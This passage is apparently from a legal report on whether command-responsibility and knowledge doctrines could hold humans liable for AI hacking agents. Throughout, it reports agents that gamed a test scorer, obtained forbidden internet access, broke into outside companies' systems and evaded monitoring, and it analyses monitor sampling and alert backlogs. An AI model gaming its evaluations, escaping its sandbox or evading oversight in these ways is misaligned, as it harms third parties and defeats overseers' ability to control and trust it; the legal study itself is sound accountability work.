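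Buchan and Tsagourias argue in detail that command responsibility can extend to machines. They write about autonomous cyber weapons, which resemble OpenAI's hacking agents more than drones do. Their main example is Stuxnet, a computer worm that somebody smuggled into Iran's Natanz nuclear facility, probably on a USB stick. It found the controllers that ran the uranium centrifuges, made them spin the centrifuges too fast, and sent false readings to the staff. Natanz was not connected to the internet, so whoever released the worm could not communicate with it afterwards.

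Those who would treat an autonomous weapon as a subordinate argue that soldiers also make their own decisions, and count as subordinates because they do so within a system of orders, supervision and correction. An autonomous weapon can operate within such a system too. A commander can tell it what to attack, limit where and for how long it operates, watch it in real time, and replace or withdraw it. If these powers work in practice, the commander has effective control.

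Buchan and Tsagourias accept that a commander's control becomes doubtful when a weapon acts too quickly for anyone to intervene, sends back more data than the commander can read, or operates in a closed network, as Stuxnet did. Control is absent when a weapon goes "rogue" and pursues a goal of its own outside the commander's framework. But a weapon that carries out an order in an unexpected way, because it processed the information differently, is still under command.

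This distinction would be very hard to apply to the July incident, in which OpenAI's agents were apparently trying to fool the scorer of their test. One could say that they were pursuing their assigned goal, a good score, by forbidden means and so remained under command, or that cheating the scorer was a goal of their own. On the second reading, nobody had effective control and the doctrine would not apply, although this is the kind of case in which people want someone held responsible.

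### The case against

Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, rejects the comparison between weapons and soldiers. Armies decide when to aim, limit, replace or withdraw all their weapons, yet nobody thinks a rifle is a subordinate. For Spadaro, control over a tool differs in kind from control over people. Commanders train soldiers on the assumption that they have common sense and a basic morality, and can threaten them with punishment if training fails. They can also delegate authority to soldiers, who then have legal duties that no weapon has, however sophisticated it is.

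This is a serious problem for Buchan and Tsagourias, because most of the powers they rely on are powers that people have over any machine. They could reply that an AI agent, unlike a rifle, can understand an order and still not follow it. That makes the agent more like a soldier, but it also makes it harder to control, and the prosecution has to prove control.

Spadaro also argues, less convincingly, that commanders cannot have effective control of a weapon in the legal sense because they cannot punish it or hand it over to a court. The *Bemba* trial judges defined effective control as the ability to prevent or repress crimes or to refer them to the authorities. On a natural reading, someone who can switch a weapon off in time has the ability to prevent crimes, even if they cannot punish the weapon afterwards.

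Spadaro's better argument is that a commander is liable only if there was a crime to prevent. Most war crimes require intent and knowledge. If a machine cannot have a guilty mind, its attack on civilians is not a war crime, and its commander has not failed to prevent one. Buchan and Tsagourias reply that a wrongful act is enough. If a severely mentally ill soldier kills civilians, a commander who could have stopped him is liable even though the soldier is not. They also suggest that a weapon might meet the legal definition of knowledge, since it can register a circumstance and predict a consequence, but prefer not to rely on this.

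Spadaro answers that excuses such as mental illness are exceptional, whereas no machine can ever form a guilty mind. It is not obvious why that should help the commander, since sending a whole company of insane soldiers into a village is worse than sending one. But the text of the Rome Statute favours Spadaro. Article 28 requires "crimes", while Article 25 expressly covers someone who commits a crime through another person who is not criminally responsible. The drafters evidently knew how to cover crimes committed through someone who is not guilty, but did so only where that someone is a person.

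Under current law, a court would probably agree with Spadaro. Buchan and Tsagourias's argument would have a better chance in a court that treated command responsibility as neglect of duty, as the Yugoslavia tribunal did, because the commander's neglect is the same whether or not the subordinate had a guilty mind.

The need for a completed crime can also protect people further up the chain of command. Suppose a soldier launches an autonomous weapon without realising that it will attack civilians. The soldier lacks intent, so no human subordinate has committed a crime, and on Spadaro's reading the soldier's commander is not liable either. Spadaro accepts this and opposes rewriting the doctrine to prevent this outcome, because anyone in nominal control could then be guilty through negligence alone. Spadaro would instead make sure that a human keeps enough control over the weapon to be directly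 responsible for what it does. That person's superiors could then be liable in the ordinary way.

### Digital subordinates, or no gap at all

Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, want judges to adapt the doctrine instead. They would treat AI systems as "digital subordinates" that commanders must train and monitor, while the humans responsible for those systems would face discipline. Their main example is Lavender, an Israeli system that scores people in Gaza for likely links to militant groups. According to press reports they cite, it initially flagged as many as 37,000 men and was wrong about one time in ten, and human reviewers spent as little as 20 seconds on each target.

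A person approves each of Lavender's targets, so a court can already examine that person's conduct. Scharf and Bazzy acknowledge that such systems do not decide autonomously and that prosecutors can therefore look for a blameworthy person. Their proposal may be useful where that person is a tired analyst who approves whatever appears on the screen, because it directs attention to the commander who demanded more targets. It is less useful for agents that act without anyone's approval.

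They would also count developers and procurement officers as commanders in practice, because these people shape which targets the system selects. This goes well beyond the case law. The judges acquitted Delalić even though he had influence over what happened around Čelebići. Buchan and Tsagourias would include a programmer only in very exceptional circumstances, such as when the programmer determines how a weapon operates and the commander decides when to use it. They exclude manufacturers and developers altogether.

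As an alternative, Scharf and Bazzy propose charging people as accessories if they knowingly contribute to a system that is likely to cause unlawful harm. They rely on the ICC's conviction of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader who helped to arm the attackers of a village. But Katanga helped a group of humans who shared a criminal purpose, unlike someone who supplies a faulty targeting system to an army that means to obey the law.

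The law professor Kevin Jon Heller, whose work Spadaro cites, thinks critics have overstated the accountability gap. There is a good argument for this view. When a human pilot bombs a wedding after an honest mistake, usually no one has committed a war crime, and few people conclude that human pilots create a gap in the law. A commander who deliberately uses an autonomous weapon against civilians, or knows that it will hit them, is guilty as a perpetrator, so a conviction doesn't depend on command responsibility. The difficult cases are those where someone accepted a serious risk without intending the result. Buchan and Tsagourias note that the ICC does not generally treat recklessness as sufficient, so those cases would often go unpunished with human soldiers too. Such cases could become much more common if armies delegate more decisions to machines.

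Governments have not resolved the dispute in their talks under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In its 2019 guiding principles, the expert group warned against treating autonomous weapons as human and said any use of them should be within a responsible human chain of command. The group had a mandate to report to the convention's review conference in 2026 on the elements of a possible agreement. According to Spadaro, states' submissions to the talks suggest that they agree on the need for a human chain of command but not on how much control the humans in it must have. A principle that humans remain responsible fits almost every position in the debate because it does not identify which human should be prosecuted.

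### Bemba's tests of control, applied to an overseer

Command responsibility cannot apply directly to most civilian AI agents. It covers only genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression, so it would not cover a peacetime break-in at a software company. A legislature could still borrow the doctrine for other offences, as Article 28 already extends it to civilian superiors. The *Bemba* trial judges listed ten signs of effective control, and one can check which of them an overseer of software agents would show.

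| Sign of a commander's control | Does an overseer of software agents have it? |
|---|---|
| Official position and actual tasks | Yes. Job descriptions and duty rosters show who was in charge. |
| Power to give orders | Yes, for whoever sets the agents' task and writes their instructions. |
| Ability to make sure that subordinates obey | Partly. OpenAI's agents gained internet access that the company had forbidden. |
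| Ability to regroup units or change the command structure | Yes, for the engineer who configures the system and can change which agents direct others. |
| Power to promote, replace, remove or discipline, and to open investigations | Partly. An overseer can replace, remove and investigate agents. Promotion and discipline make little sense. |
| Authority to send forces into action and withdraw them | Yes, unless the agents are running code on machines that the overseer cannot reach. |
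| Control over weapons and communications | Yes, in the form of computing power, passwords, software tools and network access. |
| Control over finances | An executive has it. Somebody on monitoring duty usually does not. |
| Ability to represent the forces to outsiders | Barely. An executive can speak for the company, but nobody negotiates for the agents. |
| Standing for the ideology that the subordinates follow | No. A model does not obey because it admires the chief executive. |

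A developer's staff collectively have most of the practical powers on the list, but the company divides them among several people, whereas Bemba had nearly all of them himself. The engineer sets the task, the executive controls the budget, and the person on monitoring duty may only be able to stop a run. A court looking for one commander might find several people with partial control, or might settle on the person whose control is easiest to see.

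Customers have even less control. The Australian user whose agent allegedly hacked a fitness-class booking system could give it instructions and switch it off, but the developer decided how it was trained. The *Bemba* trial judges treated disobedience, a malfunctioning chain of command and interference by intermediaries as evidence against a commander's control. An overseer's lawyer could cite all three.

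Obedience is particularly hard to establish in large groups of agents. Spadaro cites research on military swarms which found that an operator cannot control the swarm itself, only how its members respond to each other and their surroundings. The OpenAI agents that shared a message board pose a similar problem, because an instruction to one of them may have little effect once the others have shared a different plan.

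Meeting every item on the list would not prove that an AI agent is a subordinate. The judges compiled the list to establish who was in charge of a group of soldiers, and had no reason to ask whether soldiers can be subordinates. The manager of an automated warehouse can also deploy, regroup and withdraw its forklifts, but that does not make the forklifts subordinates. The list is more useful for deciding whom to hold answerable, because it is based on the powers each person really had rather than on job titles.

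### What punishing a model could mean

A commander who learns of a crime too late to prevent it must still respond. Armies do this through discipline or by sending the suspect to court. For autonomous weapons, Buchan and Tsagourias propose repair instead of discipline, noting that the *Bemba* trial judges defined "repress" with words such as "subdue" and "restrain", which need not involve punishment. A commander can repress a weapon's misconduct by having its code corrected, deactivating it or withdrawing it until it is safe. The equivalents for an AI agent would be retraining the model, removing its permissions, or taking it out of service.

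Spadaro doubts that these steps serve any of the purposes of punishment, which she lists as retribution, incapacitation, deterrence and rehabilitation. That seems too strong, because switching off an agent incapacitates it. Retraining also resembles rehabilitation, at least superficially, because a developer can give a model low scores for breaking into servers, and training then makes that behaviour less likely. But this is closer to repairing a product than to condemning a wrongdoer. Retraining also does not deter as a court-martial does, by making other soldiers who see the punishment fear the same.

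The difference may matter less for the overseer than it seems. Victims mainly need the overseer to stop the agent, find out what it did and prevent a recurrence, and the overseer can do all of this without punishing the agent. The overseer can also report the incident to the authorities, who can investigate the people involved. Buchan and Tsagourias suggest that a commander who has lost contact with a cyber weapon in an enemy's network may have to warn the enemy that the weapon is there. A civilian overseer has a much stronger reason to warn a company whose systems an agent has broken into, because the overseer and the company are not at war.

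### The duties that remain

The strongest objections to treating AI agents as subordinates concern making one person guilty of a machine's crime. They do not apply to a law that holds people liable for neglecting their own duties to supervise. A legislature could create such an offence without deciding whether an agent can have a guilty mind, or whether an overseer's power over it counts as command.

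Military lawyers have already described many of the duties. Spadaro rejects the idea of a machine subordinate, but would still have commanders ensure that operators know how a system works, how it might malfunction and how to deactivate it. He would also have them limit where and when it operates, and obtain reports on what it has done. Buchan and Tsagourias would require testing before deployment, protection against tampering, and limits on automatic software updates that might undermine the weapon's compliance with the law. They don't expect a commander to check every line of code or predict every action, but they think a reasonable commander would not deploy a weapon where he can neither control it nor reliably predict what it will do.

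Applied strictly to civilian life, that last requirement would rule out much current testing, because developers test agents partly to find out what they will do. A sensible version would allow unpredictable behaviour inside a sealed environment and forbid it where the agent can reach other people's systems. In July, this version would have made whoever could decide whether the test had a route to the internet responsible, as well as the person watching the alerts.

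The duties should also pass to whoever takes over a system. International courts have so far refused to hold a new commander liable for failing to punish crimes from before he took charge. Buchan and Tsagourias disagree, arguing that someone who inherits a weapon with a record of unlawful attacks must have it reassessed, reprogrammed or retired. This makes particular sense for software because a faulty model can remain in use long after the people who trained it have changed jobs.

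Applying *Bemba* would usefully limit an offence of this kind by requiring the prosecution to name a measure that was available to the accused at the time and show that a careful overseer would have taken it. The court would also have to allow for reasonable judgments about the measure's drawbacks. These limits should protect a junior monitor who could stop a run but had no say in how the company designed it. They might also protect senior people too much, if a distant executive could escape liability just by pointing to an internal inquiry.

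Such an offence would become easier to prove with each incident. Spadaro expects that nobody will be guilty for a weapon's first malfunction in many cases, because the operator did not foresee it. Afterwards, both operator and superior are on notice, and the superior may have to withdraw the system until it is fixed. Four large developers have already disclosed intrusions by their own models, so people who run similar tests at those companies will find it hard to call the next intrusion a first malfunction.

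## What an overseer must have known

An engineer who starts a hacking test may know only that models of this kind can misbehave, because agents have broken out of tests before. She may know that this deployment will probably go wrong, because the test has an open route to the internet and the same model escaped from the last two tests like it. Or she may know that a particular act is under way, because she is watching an agent copy files from a stranger's server.

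Everyone who runs such tests now knows that agents can break out, so a law that required only general knowledge of the danger would cover almost everyone in the industry. Requiring knowledge of the particular act would exclude almost all of them, because hardly anyone learns of a break-in while it is happening. OpenAI's staff took about a week to discover theirs in July.

### Six tests of knowledge

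Existing law includes both extremes and several positions between them. *Park* requires no knowledge. Under the statute of the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, the ICTY, having reason to know is enough. The International Criminal Court's Rome Statute has one test for military commanders and a more demanding one for civilian superiors. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, directors and officers owe their company a duty of oversight, and the Delaware Court of Chancery treated a breach as a form of bad faith in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023). The federal hacking statute, the U.S. Code's *Fraud and related activity in connection with computers*, requires knowing or intentional access.

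Most of these laws would not cover an agent's break-in at all, so the last column of the table is partly hypothetical.

| Test | Wording | What would satisfy it for an overseer of AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| *Park* (US food and drug misdemeanour) | No knowledge required | Nothing about her state of mind. She had the authority to prevent or stop the violation and did not. |
| Yugoslavia tribunal | "knew or had reason to know" | Information was available to her that pointed to a risk of this kind of misconduct by her agents. |
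| Rome Statute, military commanders | "either knew or, owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known" | A diligent overseer in her position would have found out. |
| Rome Statute, civilian superiors | "either knew, or consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" the crimes | She had clear evidence of what the agents were doing, or were about to do, and chose to ignore it. |
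| Delaware duty of oversight (directors and officers only) | Bad faith, such as "consciously ignoring red flags" | She knew of a warning and ignored it, or never tried to set up a system that would produce warnings. |
| US hacking statute | "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization" | She meant the agents to enter a system and knew the facts that made their entry unauthorised. |

### What counts as notice

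The Yugoslavia tribunal's judges have explained their test in the most detail. A superior is liable only if information available to him would have put him on notice of crimes. In the 2001 appeal over the Čelebići prison camp, prosecutors argued that a superior also has "reason to know" of crimes if he lacks information only because he seriously neglected his duty to obtain it. The judges rejected this because it came close to convicting people for negligence or without any fault. They found that in the trials after the Second World War, courts that spoke of a duty to know had also found that the accused had some warning. The industrialist Hermann Roechling, for example, could not have missed the prisoners' uniforms when he inspected his works.

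The information can be quite general. It may be written or oral, and it need not come from a monitoring system or describe a particular crime. The judges suggested that it might be enough for a commander to hear that some of his soldiers were violent or unstable, or had been drinking before a mission. The closest equivalent for an AI agent is probably the developer's testing. If those tests show that a model often breaks rules to get a better score, whoever gives it hacking tools has been warned about this tendency.

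Later rulings make the test clearer. The IRMCT, the tribunals' successor body, collects them in *Had reason to know standard*. Pavle Strugar's forces shelled the Old Town of Dubrovnik. The trial judges required notice of a strong risk that they would do so, but the appeal judges held that notice of a risk was enough if the information was alarming enough to justify further inquiry. In the case of Ignace Bagilishema, a Rwandan mayor, judges distinguished between knowing about the general situation and having information that one's own subordinates might commit crimes. In the case of Milorad Krnojelac, who ran a prison, they held that the information must point to the particular offence. Knowing that guards beat prisoners does not by itself give a superior reason to know of torture, because a beating is torture only if it is inflicted for a prohibited purpose.

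OpenAI had two warnings in late May, the agents' message-board activity and their forbidden internet access, which would be a good test of the Krnojelac ruling. The messages between agents gave little indication that they might break into a company. A defence lawyer could add that going online without permission is a lesser wrong that merely has something in common with a break-in. But the agents' assigned task was hacking, and they could hardly attack an outside company without internet access. A prosecutor could argue that the task and the access together were alarming enough to require an inquiry. That seems the better argument, but it works only against people who had the information, and the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board.

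The Rome Statute's "should have known" standard might cover those leaders too. According to a 2009 filing in Bemba's case at the International Criminal Court, the phrase goes beyond a passive requirement of notice. The Čelebići judges thought the two standards barely differed once "reason to know" included a duty to follow up on general information. The standards differ most when there is no information to follow up on, as when a company does not monitor an entire category of tests.

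But most people who oversee AI agents are civilians. A legal textbook extract in the International Criminal Court (2018) record of the Bemba case describes the civilian test as a "higher standard". If a legislature copied Article 28 word for word, an overseer at a software company would be liable only for ignoring information that "clearly indicated" the agents' offences, so ignoring an ambiguous log entry would not be enough.

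### Red flags for directors and officers

Delaware's duty of oversight is civil, and shareholders usually enforce it by suing on the company's behalf. Damages go to the company, so a business that the company's AI agent had hacked would receive nothing. The duty comes from *Caremark*, a 1996 decision that the Delaware Supreme Court later adopted in *Stone v. Ritter*. Directors who did not know of the harm are liable only for a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight, such as making no attempt to set up a reporting system.

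The law firm Mayer Brown (2019) explains that in *Stone*, employees had failed to report problems, but no red flags reached the board and the directors were not liable. Simpson Thacher, another law firm, concludes that it is not enough to argue that an attentive board "should have been aware" of misconduct. A shareholder must therefore prove more about a director's state of mind than an ICC prosecutor must prove about a general's.

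The court was less forgiving in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), which concerned a listeria outbreak at the ice cream maker Blue Bell. Managers had received test reports of listeria in some plants, according to the American Agricultural Law Association's *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill*, but the complaint alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety. The directors pointed out that the company had complied with regulations. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) recounts the court's reply that nominal compliance did not show that the board itself was monitoring food safety. The court held that the board had to "try", meaning make a good faith effort, to do that monitoring.

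Goodwin's *The Caremark Chimera* (2019) stresses that food safety was "essential and mission critical" for Blue Bell. Keeping agents inside their test environments is arguably just as central for a company that trains them to hack. A board that never asked for reports on this would face a serious risk of liability. A board that received a short, somewhat optimistic report every quarter would probably not be liable, because the law only requires it to try to oversee the company.

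The McDonald's case extended the duty from directors to officers. Shareholders alleged that David Fairhurst, the company's head of human resources, had ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment, including coordinated complaints and a strike in ten cities. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster held that officers must try to get the information they need for their own areas and must report red flags upward. They might also have to report an especially serious red flag outside their areas. A developer's head of safety would fit this description well, but the person assigned to monitor the system is usually not an officer and so would not have this duty.

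Fairhurst's state of mind was unusually easy to infer. He was himself accused of harassment several times, and Laster thought it reasonable to infer that a harasser had consciously ignored harassment by others. A court could not draw the same inference about a head of safety whose AI system broke into servers, because the officer would not have personally done the same thing. Plaintiffs would need an email, a meeting note or an alert that the officer had plainly seen. In March 2023 Laster dismissed the oversight claims against the McDonald's directors, repeating that plaintiffs must give grounds to infer that directors "knew about a problem", as The D&O Diary's *Breach of Duty of Oversight Claims Against McDonald's Directors Dismissed* (2023) reports.

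Delaware-style oversight of AI is still largely untested. Petrin's *AI Accountability from the Outside In* (2026) found almost no specific guidance from judges on directors' duties concerning AI. Petrin's *Corporate Accountability for AI* suggests that successful lawsuits over harm from AI can count as red flags. A company's own disclosure that its agents broke into someone else's systems should surely count too.

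### Intent and the hacking statute

The hacking offence that best matches the July incident punishes anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization", as quoted in State Center Community College District's *Computer Fraud*. Another subsection, which WIPO Lex reprints, requires that the person act "knowingly and with intent to defraud". Showing that an engineer was reckless about whether her agents would get into a stranger's computer would not be enough.

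Justice Department policy makes such a case even harder. According to *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time of the conduct, the facts that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, who used to head the cybersecurity unit in the department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he would not be looking at a charge under the current statute. The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that the published accounts of July's events would read like an indictment with a confession in it if one replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". Ohm's comparison conveys how serious the conduct was, but no employee is known to have had the thoughts that the agents wrote down, so a prosecutor would lack evidence that a person had the required knowledge.

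Petrin sees two narrow gaps in the law on AI. One is offences that require knowledge or intent, and the other is unforeseeable harm that occurs even though everyone took reasonable care. Some American courts have narrowed the first gap for companies through what Petrin calls "collective scienter", which attributes the combined knowledge of several employees to the company. A court might combine what OpenAI's separate teams knew, for example, and find that the company knew something no single person did. This would not help convict a named individual, because her guilt depends on what she herself knew or intended.

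### After the first disclosed hack

The July incident was the first of several. Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In one of them, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic later reviewed the four cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems, as CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September. On September 29, Reuters reported that OpenAI's models had also accessed Australian government systems without authorisation.

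Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at the firm Rimon, told Johnson in an interview that only the first company could say it didn't know its models could do this. After the second, third or fourth incident, Kajunju argued, another one is "at a minimum knowing". Kajunju conceded that applying the hacking statute would be complicated, but thought it would be in the spirit of the law.

The argument is persuasive that an overseer could not claim to be surprised, but it does not establish that she knew of any particular intrusion. A car rental company knows that some of its customers will speed today, but nobody would call it a knowing participant in one customer's offence when it does not know that he is speeding. Similarly, an engineer who has read about these incidents knows that her agents might break out, but not that they are inside a particular company's servers at a particular time, which is roughly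 what the hacking statute would require her to know.

This distinction can be hard to apply when a small risk is taken many times. Suppose one hacking test in fifty ends in an intrusion. An engineer who runs a single test faces a 2% risk and can reasonably expect no intrusion. An executive who approves fifty such tests a year faces a 64% chance of at least one, if the tests are independent. The executive knows that harm is likely, though not when or to whom. The Rome Statute defines knowledge of a consequence as awareness that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events", and a 64% chance is well short of that. Approving the tests despite that risk would, however, be strong evidence of recklessness if the executive had no good reason to accept it.

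Earlier incidents carry more weight under a "reason to know" test. The tribunal's appeal judges held in *Hadžihasanović* that a superior who knows of past crimes does not automatically know that the same subordinates will commit more. But past crimes may be alarming enough to require an inquiry, especially if the superior left them unpunished. For AI agents, fixing the fault is the equivalent of punishing the crime. A developer that ran the same model in the same setup after an intrusion would be in a much worse position than one that had closed the network route and tested the fix.

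It also matters whose model misbehaved. On the reasoning in Bagilishema's case, an engineer at Meta who read about the Hugging Face attack in July learned about the general situation, while an engineer at OpenAI learned something about her own agents. This distinction may be less sharp for software than for soldiers, because developers train their models in broadly similar ways. Once four developers had reported the same kind of failure, an engineer at a fifth would struggle to explain why her company's models should be different.

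In Anthropic's four incidents, the models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. An overseer who also believed it was a simulation could have read every command as it was issued and seen an agent attacking a target, as the test intended, without knowing that the target was real. Under the Justice Department's policy, she would lack the knowledge that matters. The person who should have known was whoever was responsible for checking the network connection.

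Some scholars would treat general knowledge of the danger as enough for liability. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) worries about agents that use online platforms to hire people for parts of a crime, when those people may not know what they are contributing to. Krook proposes strict liability for users where the risk is common knowledge, and separate offences requiring intent for those who knowingly bypass an agent's safeguards. Under this rule, each publicised hack would expand what users could be liable for. That seems harsh on the Australian who wanted a place in a fitness class, since he is much less likely than a developer to follow news about escaped agents.

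### One person and 200,000 actions

Whether an overseer knew of a particular act depends on how much she can read. Suppose a company assigns one person to watch 1,000 agents, each of which takes 200 actions a day. At five seconds per action, she would need about 278 hours to read one day's 200,000 actions, which is a full day's work for 35 people.

She therefore reads a random 1% of the actions, which takes nearly three hours. If ten of the day's actions are bad, the chance that her sample includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. To raise that chance to 95%, she would have to read roughly a quarter of the actions, which would take 72 hours. Even these figures overstate how much she can catch, because they assume that she recognises a bad action in five seconds, and an agent breaking into a server may take many steps that look harmless individually.

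Sampling works much better when misconduct is common. If one action in twenty is bad, an overseer has a 64% chance of finding one in the first 20 she reads and will almost certainly find many by the end of the day. The Čelebići judges reasoned similarly that Yamashita must have had some notice of his troops' atrocities because they were so widespread and went on for so long. Some 700 agents took part in the July attack, so even light sampling of their activity might well have revealed it. A court could reasonably expect an overseer to notice misconduct on that scale, but not ten bad actions in 200,000.

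She should have known mainly how much her own checks cover, then. She can work out that her sample misses 90% of days with ten bad actions, and she should tell someone who can act on it. If she has, it matters more what her manager knew when deciding that one reader was enough.

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that better staffing would not solve the problem. Their example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. If she approves each message, she loses the benefit of having the agent, and if she only reviews general patterns, she will notice some harms too late. They propose that she set rules before the agent starts, including when it must stop and ask, and inspect the logs afterwards. She would then be answerable for the outcome even if she was not at fault, because she had an earlier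 opportunity to take precautions.

Baum and colleagues are concerned with moral answerability, a weaker consequence than prison. Their account is still useful to a court because it moves the question of knowledge to a time when a human was making decisions. Even an engineer who cannot say what agent 614 was doing at 3:12 in the morning can say what she knew about the model's record and the network when she wrote the agent's permissions.

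### Does an unread alert count?

The company could have software read all 200,000 actions instead. Suppose it catches nine of the ten bad actions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. The overseer would get nine real alerts a day and about 2,000 false ones. Checking them all at two minutes each would take her 67 hours, so most will go unread. On the day that agents break into another company, the alert about the break-in is among those she hasn't read.

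Under the Yugoslavia tribunal's test, that alert could count against her. The appeal judges said that the information only had to be provided or available to the superior, even if he had not "actually acquainted himself" with it. Otherwise a commander could escape liability by leaving his mail unopened. But they also required courts to consider the superior's particular situation, and later rulings refer to "sufficiently alarming" information. An alert of a kind that is wrong more than 99% of the time is not very alarming. If the monitor had ranked it as severe and paged her, with OpenAI's 30-minute deadline running, it would be much harder to excuse her for not reading it.

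The other tests would treat the alert differently. A court that asked whether she should have known would have to decide whether a diligent overseer would have reached that alert in time. A court could not find that she "consciously disregarded" an alert she never saw, unless she had decided to stop opening alerts. Her employer's directors would not be liable under Delaware law if nobody had told them about the backlog. An unread alert would be of almost no use to a prosecutor under the hacking statute.

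The people who set the monitor's sensitivity and decide how many staff read its output therefore determine much of what she can know. They may see the problem clearly themselves, because unread alerts are easy to count. An executive who sees that 1,700 alerts go unread every day knows that the company is not really monitoring its agents, even if the executive knows nothing about any particular agent.

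Even a well-staffed company can miss some of what its AI systems do. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) reported several ways an agent could avoid OpenAI's monitoring as it stood in July. It also noted that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the exercise began, though the company has since started to. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read.

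These reviews help an overseer accused of missing something that no monitor showed her, but they help her superiors less. After October, nobody in charge at OpenAI could treat a lack of alerts as proof that the agents were behaving, and an executive who left a known gap in monitoring open would have good reason to know that misconduct there might go unseen.

### When it pays not to look

If overseers can be convicted only for what they actually knew, they have a reason to avoid finding out. An overseer who reads the logs and finds hints of a break-in must act or risk conviction, while one with the same access who never opens them can't be convicted. Under a rule based on what overseers should have known, the second overseer's ignorance is no defence, so she does better to read the logs while she can still stop the agents.

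Wilful blindness is meant to cover the second overseer. The Čelebići judges accepted that a court may presume knowledge when a superior had the means to find out and "deliberately refrained" from doing so. But someone must then prove why she did not look. People leave logs unread because they are busy, and companies skip monitoring to save money. OpenAI did not run its monitoring programs on the July test, but nothing it has published suggests that anyone left them off to stay ignorant.

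The weakness of the "reason to know" test is that it can favor companies that monitor less. The Čelebići judges said that failing to set up a monitoring system may be a breach of military discipline but is not necessarily a crime. Since only available information counts, a company that monitors nothing produces no alerts for a prosecutor to find, while a careful company produces thousands, any of which might later be treated as a warning that somebody should have read. A cautious lawyer might well advise the careful company to keep fewer records. *Marchand* and the McDonald's ruling remove some of this advantage, because directors who never try to monitor a critical risk are acting in bad faith, and so are officers who never try to get the information they need for their own area. But the duty does not extend to managers below officer rank, who may be the ones deciding which tests to monitor.

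A "should have known" rule is the best of the six for encouraging people to look, if courts do not apply it with hindsight. After a break-in, the one relevant log line can seem obvious to investigators, but the overseer had 200,000 lines and did not know which mattered. Judges could draw on the *Bemba* appeal and require the prosecution to identify the log entry or alert she should have read, when it reached her, and what she would have had to leave unread to get to it.

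## Regimes that already name a person for an automated system

Several laws make companies name a person in advance for an automated system, or for the part of the business that runs it. This settles who is in charge of what, which investigators can otherwise spend months working out after an accident. The named person's duties vary widely between these laws, and regulators have seldom used the laws against anyone. The best-documented case comes from British banking.

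### Senior managers in British finance

Britain's Senior Managers Regime began in March 2016, after a financial crisis in which regulators struggled to hold top bankers to account. It started with banks and now covers most of the financial industry. Two regulators enforce it. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) polices how firms treat customers and behave in markets.

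Each firm must assign its most important functions to particular people. Financier Worldwide's *Senior Managers Regime* listed up to 17 such functions when the regime was new. A regulator approves each person as fit for the role, and a "statement of responsibilities" sets out what that person answers for. The regime requires no particular qualification, and the regulator judges whether each person is competent. It rests on the assumption that someone so senior has the staff and budget to do the job.

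Under *Misconduct* (2020), a section of the Financial Services and Markets Act, a senior manager is guilty of misconduct if the firm broke a regulatory requirement, the manager was responsible for the activity concerned, and the manager did not take the steps that someone in that position "could reasonably be expected to take" to avoid the breach. This test is similar to the *Park* test for American food executives, except that the regulator must also show that the manager fell short of a reasonable standard.

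The FCA or PRA can impose an unlimited fine on the manager, suspend them or ban them from the industry, and FCA rules forbid a firm from paying an FCA fine for its staff. In 2013 Parliament also made it a crime, punishable by up to seven years in prison, for a senior manager to cause a bank to fail through a reckless decision. No court has convicted anyone of this crime.

Parliament originally passed a harsher version of the duty, which would have required managers to prove that they had taken reasonable steps once the regulator had proved a breach in their area. A parliamentary commission on banking standards had strongly recommended reversing the burden of proof in this way, and both regulators supported it, according to Venkata (2016), in *A change of heart*. Critics called it "guilty until proven innocent" and feared it would drive talented bankers out of London. The Treasury gave way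 in October 2015, and Kingsley Napley's *Holding individuals to account in financial services* quotes its promise that the reversal would not take effect when the regime started. City AM's *Treasury backs down on controversial guilty until proven innocent rule for bankers* reported that the Bank of England said dropping the reversal made little difference.

That may have been true for ordinary banking, where regulators and firms broadly agree on what careful management looks like. The burden of proof would matter more for AI agents, because there is no settled practice yet and whoever has to prove what was reasonable starts at a disadvantage. Managers who bore that burden would probably collect many sign-offs and consultants' reports, whether or not these made the agents safer. But the regulator, which bears the burden now, has to work out what a manager should have done from records kept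 by the manager's own firm.

Under an earlier regime, the FCA's predecessor tried to fine John Pottage, the head of wealth management at UBS, £100,000 over weaknesses in the business's controls. In 2012 a tribunal ruled against the regulator, finding that Pottage had acted reasonably. Francis, in *Gone to Pottage*, called the decision a serious blow to the regulator's attempts to hold senior people at large firms responsible for compliance failures.

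### The failed migration at TSB

TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, used to run on computers belonging to its former parent, Lloyds. After the Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB in 2015, the two banks planned to move TSB to a new platform that Sabadell's technology subsidiary, SABIS, would build and operate. TSB's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, had previously run the Spanish arm of SABIS.

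The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) shows that Abarca's responsibility for the migration was already documented, so it did not have to be argued over afterwards. His statement of responsibilities covered TSB's information technology and the design and management of the migration. He was also in charge of the relationship with SABIS, and the bank's risk register named him as the owner of the risk that the migration would cause "operational instability".

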